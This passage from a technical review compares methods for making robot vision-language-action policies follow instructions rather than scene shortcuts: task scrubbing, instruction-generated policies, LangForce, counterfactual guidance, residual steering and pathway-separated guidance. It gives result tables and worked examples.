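This didn't erase the cue, since a new classifier trained afterwards could still identify the task from the image. Gerigk and colleagues conclude that the cue kept changing form during training while the instruction stayed the same, so the action network couldn't come to depend on the cue. In the two-weight model of learning, this would slow the growth of the weight on the scene and leave more of the error for the instruction to correct.

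Scrubbing was tested on several policies, with viewpoint as the cue in LIBERO and background colour as the cue in RoboTwin. The table shows success rates when the cue conflicts with the instruction, averaged over three training runs.

| Policy | Viewpoint cue, ordinary training | Viewpoint cue, scrubbed | Background cue, ordinary training | Background cue, scrubbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% | 73% | 5% | 86% |
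| SmolVLA with older backbone | 4% | 64% | 0% | 83% |
| SmolVLA, action expert without pretraining | 4% | 64% | 0% | 45% |
| π0 | 0% | 48% | 0% | 62% |
| π0.5 | 0% | 28% | 0% | 39% |

π0 stopped taking the shortcut entirely under both cues. π0.5 was the least reliable. With the viewpoint cue, one of its three runs still followed the viewpoint about 90% of the time, and success on the trained pairs fell from 66% to 45%. On a real robot with both a coloured cup and a towel as cues, scrubbing raised SmolVLA's success from 47.5% to 92.5%, and that of the version with the older backbone from 0% to 100%, though each figure comes from a single trained policy.

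Scrubbing needs no new demonstrations, but it needs new tests to choose $w$. The best value ranged from 0.175 to 12 depending on the policy and the setting, and Gerigk and colleagues chose it by checking success on the crossed pairs. They have no reliable way to choose it from the original combinations alone. Someone who could run those tests could probably also record a few demonstrations of the same combinations.

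The tests also could not detect the instruction shortcut, because in all three setups each instruction referred to the same place in testing as in training, such as the mat on the left. A policy that had only learned to go left on hearing one sentence and right on hearing the other would have passed. All the experiments involve only two tasks, so it is unclear how scrubbing would affect a policy with many tasks, some of which require it to see things that also identify the task, such as an open drawer.

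### Generating the policy from the instruction

*DISC* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues) changes the architecture instead of the loss. One network takes only the instruction as input and outputs all the weights of a second, smaller network. The second network controls the robot from the camera images and joint positions, without receiving the instruction. This takes the branched driving networks further, since each instruction gets its own policy without anyone having to list the instructions beforehand.

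This design may make the policy less likely to learn shortcuts, but it can't rule them out, as Ren and colleagues say it does. The first network could output the same weights for every sentence, and those weights could encode "fetch the mug at the first table and the bowl at the second". The policy would then ignore its instructions, with the same loss as before.

The results are still good for a network with about 30 million parameters and no pretraining on robot data. The network succeeded in 94.3% of trials on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 tasks, compared with 91.6% for π0 and 95.7% for π0.5. When asked to turn on a stove and then put a frying pan on it, it succeeded in 92% and 96% of trials in two kitchens, while π0.5 succeeded in 30% and 60%. In Ren and colleagues' example, π0.5 skipped the stove and only moved the pan, which was another task from the same scene.

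Ren and colleagues tested the design on a real robot, training it to put any of three fruits into any of three containers, with all the fruits and containers on the table each time. It succeeded in 86.4% of trials, compared with 78.5% for the best alternative. But the nine tasks share a scene, so every policy needed the instruction to tell which task to do. The experiment doesn't show how well the design works when the scenes in the training data are enough to identify the task.

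### Where the right answer can come from

*LangForce* describes its method as a way to recover language-following policies from biased data. Whether that is possible depends on how biased the data are. If each table always came with the same request, a policy that follows the request and one that ignores it can behave identically in every recorded situation, so any loss that depends only on that behaviour will be the same for both.

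The loss could also include combinations of scene and instruction that never occurred in the recordings. For example, we could show the network the first table with a request for the bowl and reward any change in the movement. A policy that ignores instructions would score badly, but one that swung the arm into an empty corner would score as well as one that fetched the bowl. The recordings contain no example of the right movement for this combination, so we can't use them to determine which change is correct.

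So if a policy trained on such data does fetch the bowl, the cause must be something other than the loss. The data may have included a few requests that couldn't be predicted from the scene. Pretraining may have taught the network what bowls look like and how to pick things up. The network may also carry over what it learned at the second table, where "bowl" was always paired with reaching for a bowl. A method that uses no new data can still help, but what it can add on its own is limited.

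The scrubbing experiments show that the limit can be less severe in practice than in theory. In training, the background always revealed the task, so the instruction gave no information that the image didn't, but SmolVLA still succeeded in 86% of the crossed trials after scrubbing. The model had been trained on both movements and both sentences, and only had to keep matching each sentence to its movement when the background changed. Pretraining on robot actions seems to have helped, since the same architecture reached 45% without it.

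LangForce's results come from data in which the actions depended more on the instruction. On BridgeDataV2 and Fractal, the policy trained without language had a clearly higher loss than the one trained with it. In a real-robot test with vegetables, LangForce raised successes from 71 to 97 out of 120, but all four vegetables had been requested in the same scene, so the image at the start of a demonstration left 2 bits of uncertainty about the request. In another test, the policy was trained on green, blue and yellow blocks and then had to pick up a red one. It succeeded in 9 of 30 trials, compared with 2 of 30 for the ordinary version. No demonstration on that arm showed the red block being picked up, so knowledge of the colour presumably came from pretraining.

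These experiments suggest that LangForce makes better use of a signal already in the data. They don't test whether LangForce can produce such a signal when the scene fully determines the instruction.

### Exaggerating the instruction at run time

Guidance works on a policy that has already been through training. At each step it computes one action with the instruction and one without, and then exaggerates the difference:

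$$a = a_{\text{uncond}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{cond}} - a_{\text{uncond}})$$

With $\omega = 1$ the policy behaves as usual, and larger values give the instruction more influence.

Suppose the mug is 10 cm to the left of the gripper and the bowl 10 cm to the right. Without an instruction, the policy would move to −10 cm, where the mug is. When someone asks for the bowl, it moves to −4 cm, so the instruction shifts it 6 cm toward the bowl, which is not enough. Multiplying this shift by $\omega = 2$ gives −10 + 2 × 6 = +2 cm, on the bowl's side. With $\omega = 1.5$ the result is still −1 cm, and with $\omega = 5$ it is +20 cm, well past the bowl. If the policy had moved to −10 cm with or without the instruction, the shift would be zero and no value of $\omega$ would change the result.

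Fang and colleagues call their version counterfactual action guidance. They predict the no-instruction action either by omitting the instruction from the same policy's input, which requires no training, or by training a separate vision-only policy on the same recordings. The table gives averages on LIBERO-CF, their set of familiar scenes with new instructions.

| Policy | Touches the requested object | Completes the requested task | Completes the trained task |
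|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| π0.5, guided by its own output without the instruction | 40.5% | 16.8% | 43.5% |
| π0.5, guided by a separate vision-only policy | 46.3% | 21.7% | 36.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, guided by a separate vision-only policy | 11.3% | 2.1% | 41.0% |

The last two rows show the zero-difference problem on a real network. OpenVLA-OFT hardly responds to new instructions, so Fang and colleagues used stronger guidance for it ($\omega = 3$ instead of 1.5). This cut its completion of the old task by 37.6 points but raised completion of the new one by only 1.7, so the policy mostly went from completing the wrong task to completing neither.

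In image generation, where guidance originated, builders usually train one network to work both with and without the instruction by deleting it from some of the training examples. When π0.5 used guidance from a network trained this way, the arm touched the requested object in 9.5% of trials on the spatial tasks, down from 39.3% without guidance. Fang and colleagues attribute the drop to the deletions, which weaken the network's response to language. Keeping the vision-only policy in a separate network avoids the problem.

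On a real robot arm, guidance from a separate policy raised the rate of going to the correct object by 9.4 percentage points on average and the success rate by 17.2 points. But some habits persisted. When asked for the left or right one of three identical cups, π0.5 took the familiar middle cup in 15 of 20 trials without guidance and in 12 with it.

Fang and colleagues also trained the policy on 20 demonstrations of the common task while varying the number for each rarer task. Each entry shows successes out of ten, first without guidance and then with it.

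| Demonstrations of the task | Left cup | Right cup | Cup onto plate | Cup into basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 3 → 8 | 0 → 0 |
| One | 1 → 3 | 3 → 4 | 2 → 7 | 2 → 6 |
| Two | 4 → 8 | 2 → 5 | 8 → 9 | 8 → 8 |

With no demonstrations, guidance helped only on the task the policy could already do sometimes, as expected if guidance amplifies an existing response but can't create one. In the table, guidance was worth roughly one more demonstration per task. The policy succeeded 20 times out of 40 with one demonstration per task and guidance, and 22 times with two demonstrations and no guidance. Recording one more demonstration per task may be the simpler remedy where that is easy.

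Guidance also makes each decision slower. Computing a short sequence of movements took 80 milliseconds with π0.5 alone, 127 when π0.5 supplied both actions for guidance, and 133 when guidance used a separate vision-only policy. The separate policy also increased memory use from 8.5 to 16.5 gigabytes and took about three hours to train on eight H100 processors for LIBERO.

### Residual steering

Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*, use nearly the same formula but apply it to the scores from which a policy derives its probabilities:

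$$\tilde\pi(a \mid o, c) \propto \exp\big(s(a \mid o) + \gamma\,[s(a \mid o, c) - s(a \mid o)]\big)$$

If the scores are log probabilities, the bracket is the same log ratio that LangForce uses in training. Suppose a policy goes to the mug 95% of the time without an instruction and still 80% of the time when asked for the bowl. The instruction lowers the odds of choosing the mug from 19 to 4. Setting $\gamma = 2$ lowers them by the same factor again, to about 0.84, so the policy goes to the mug 46% of the time.

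Zhan and colleagues combine this residual steering with training on many rewordings that a language model writes for each instruction. They judge the result mostly by success on LIBERO when the instruction is damaged. With an empty instruction, π0 succeeded in 25.2% of trials without steering and 63.4% with it. A policy that succeeds more often without an instruction has, if anything, become better at guessing the task from the scene, so this gain isn't evidence that it follows instructions better. The formula can't explain the gain either, because with an empty instruction the two scores should be the same and the bracket zero. The steered version had a different loss curve during fine-tuning, so the improvement probably came from a change in training.

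Their tests on the Goal suite, where a policy can't succeed without language, are more relevant. Averaged over five kinds of rewording, steering alone raised π0.5's success rate from 75.6% to 76.4%, and steering with the extra wordings raised it to 78.7%. Zhan and colleagues also left two tasks out of the training data, then trained briefly on a few demonstrations of them. Average success was 49.7% for the ordinary policy, 48.0% with steering alone and 55.7% with the extra wordings alone.

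Steering alone therefore did little for π0.5. But when Zhang and colleagues tested changed requests in familiar scenes, π0.5 with the complete method went to the right object in 58.8% of trials, compared with 44.6% for ordinary π0.5. That comparison can't separate the effect of steering from the effects of the new wordings and fine-tuning.

### When the instruction points to the wrong place

Guidance assumes that the instruction pushes the arm in the right direction but too weakly. With an instruction shortcut, the instruction pushes the arm towards where the object used to be.

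Now suppose someone has swapped the mug and the bowl, so the bowl is at −10 cm and its old place is at +10 cm. Without an instruction, the arm stays at 0. The word "bowl" moves the arm 1.5 cm towards the bowl through the image, and 5.5 cm towards the bowl's old place through the direct route from instruction to action, so the arm ends up at +4 cm. Guidance with $\omega = 2$ doubles the sum of these two effects and sends the arm to +8 cm, further from the bowl than it would be without guidance.

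Zhang and colleagues found that counterfactual action guidance can make a policy worse at reaching for a moved object. They moved the alphabet soup and put the butter in its old place. π0.5 went to the soup in 21 of 50 trials without guidance but in only 5 of 50 with it, and most of the other grasps landed on the butter. Averaged over three suites with moved objects, guidance slightly lowered the rate of correct reaches, from 62.6% to 61.1%. It also lowered success on the original LIBERO tasks from 96.7% to 87.7%.

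Their alternative, pathway-separated guidance, builds on their experiments with blocked attention. At each step of generating a movement, it computes the output $v$ three times: normally, with the image tokens of the main camera unable to read the names of objects, and with the action tokens unable to read the instruction. The differences from the normal output estimate the effect of each route, $v_g$ for the one through the image and $v_d$ for the direct one. The method then strengthens the first and removes the second:

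$$\tilde v = v + 5\,v_g - v_d$$

In the example this gives 4 + 5 × (−1.5) − 5.5 = −9 cm, close to the bowl. (The real method adjusts the velocities from which π0.5 builds a movement, and the effects of the two routes needn't add up so neatly.)

With objects moved in LIBERO's Object suite, π0.5 reached the right object in 52.6% of trials with the method, compared with 22.0% without it. It completed the task in 40.8% of trials instead of 16.6%. When the target was the milk, π0.5 reached it in 46 of 50 trials, up from none. Success on the original tasks fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%. The method needs no training and no outside information about where the objects are, although Zhang and colleagues chose the factor of 5 by testing on some of the changed scenes.

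On three parts of LIBERO-CF, where the request changes but the objects stay in place, the gap between the two kinds of guidance is smaller. π0.5 reached the requested object in 17.7% of trials without guidance, 24.7% with ordinary guidance and 30.9% with separated guidance. Ordinary guidance with a trained vision-only policy did about as well as separated guidance, at 30.7%. Separating the routes evidently matters most when they lead to different places.

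The method also depends on the network having located the object. The tokens for the barbecue sauce's name favored the sauce only slightly over other objects, and neither strengthening one route nor removing the other improved π0.5's reaching for it. Distance also limited the method, which raised correct reaches only from 24% to 50% when an object had moved more than 30 cm. Replacing $v_g$ with a push in the object's true direction raised them to 81%, so the network's signal may be too weak even when it points the right way.

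The table lists what each method needs, its main result and where it still falls short.

| Method | Needs | Main result | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangForce | Retraining with two branches | SimplerEnv success 55.2% → 66.5% | Untested where the scene fully determines the instruction |
| Task scrubbing | Retraining, task labels, crossed trials to set its strength | π0 on crossed viewpoints 0% → 48% | Unreliable for π0.5, tested on two tasks at a time |
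| Policy generated from the instruction | Training a new kind of network | 86.4% on nine tasks in one scene, against 78.5% | Imprecise movements, shortcut still possible |
| Counterfactual action guidance | Two predictions per step, ideally a second policy | π0.5 on new instructions 13.2% → 21.7% | Can strengthen an instruction shortcut |
| Residual steering | Fine-tuning, two predictions per step | π0.5 on reworded instructions 75.6% → 76.4% | No gain on held-out tasks |
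| Pathway-separated guidance | Three predictions per step, access to attention | π0.5 reaching moved objects 22.0% → 52.6% | Fails if the network can't locate the named object |
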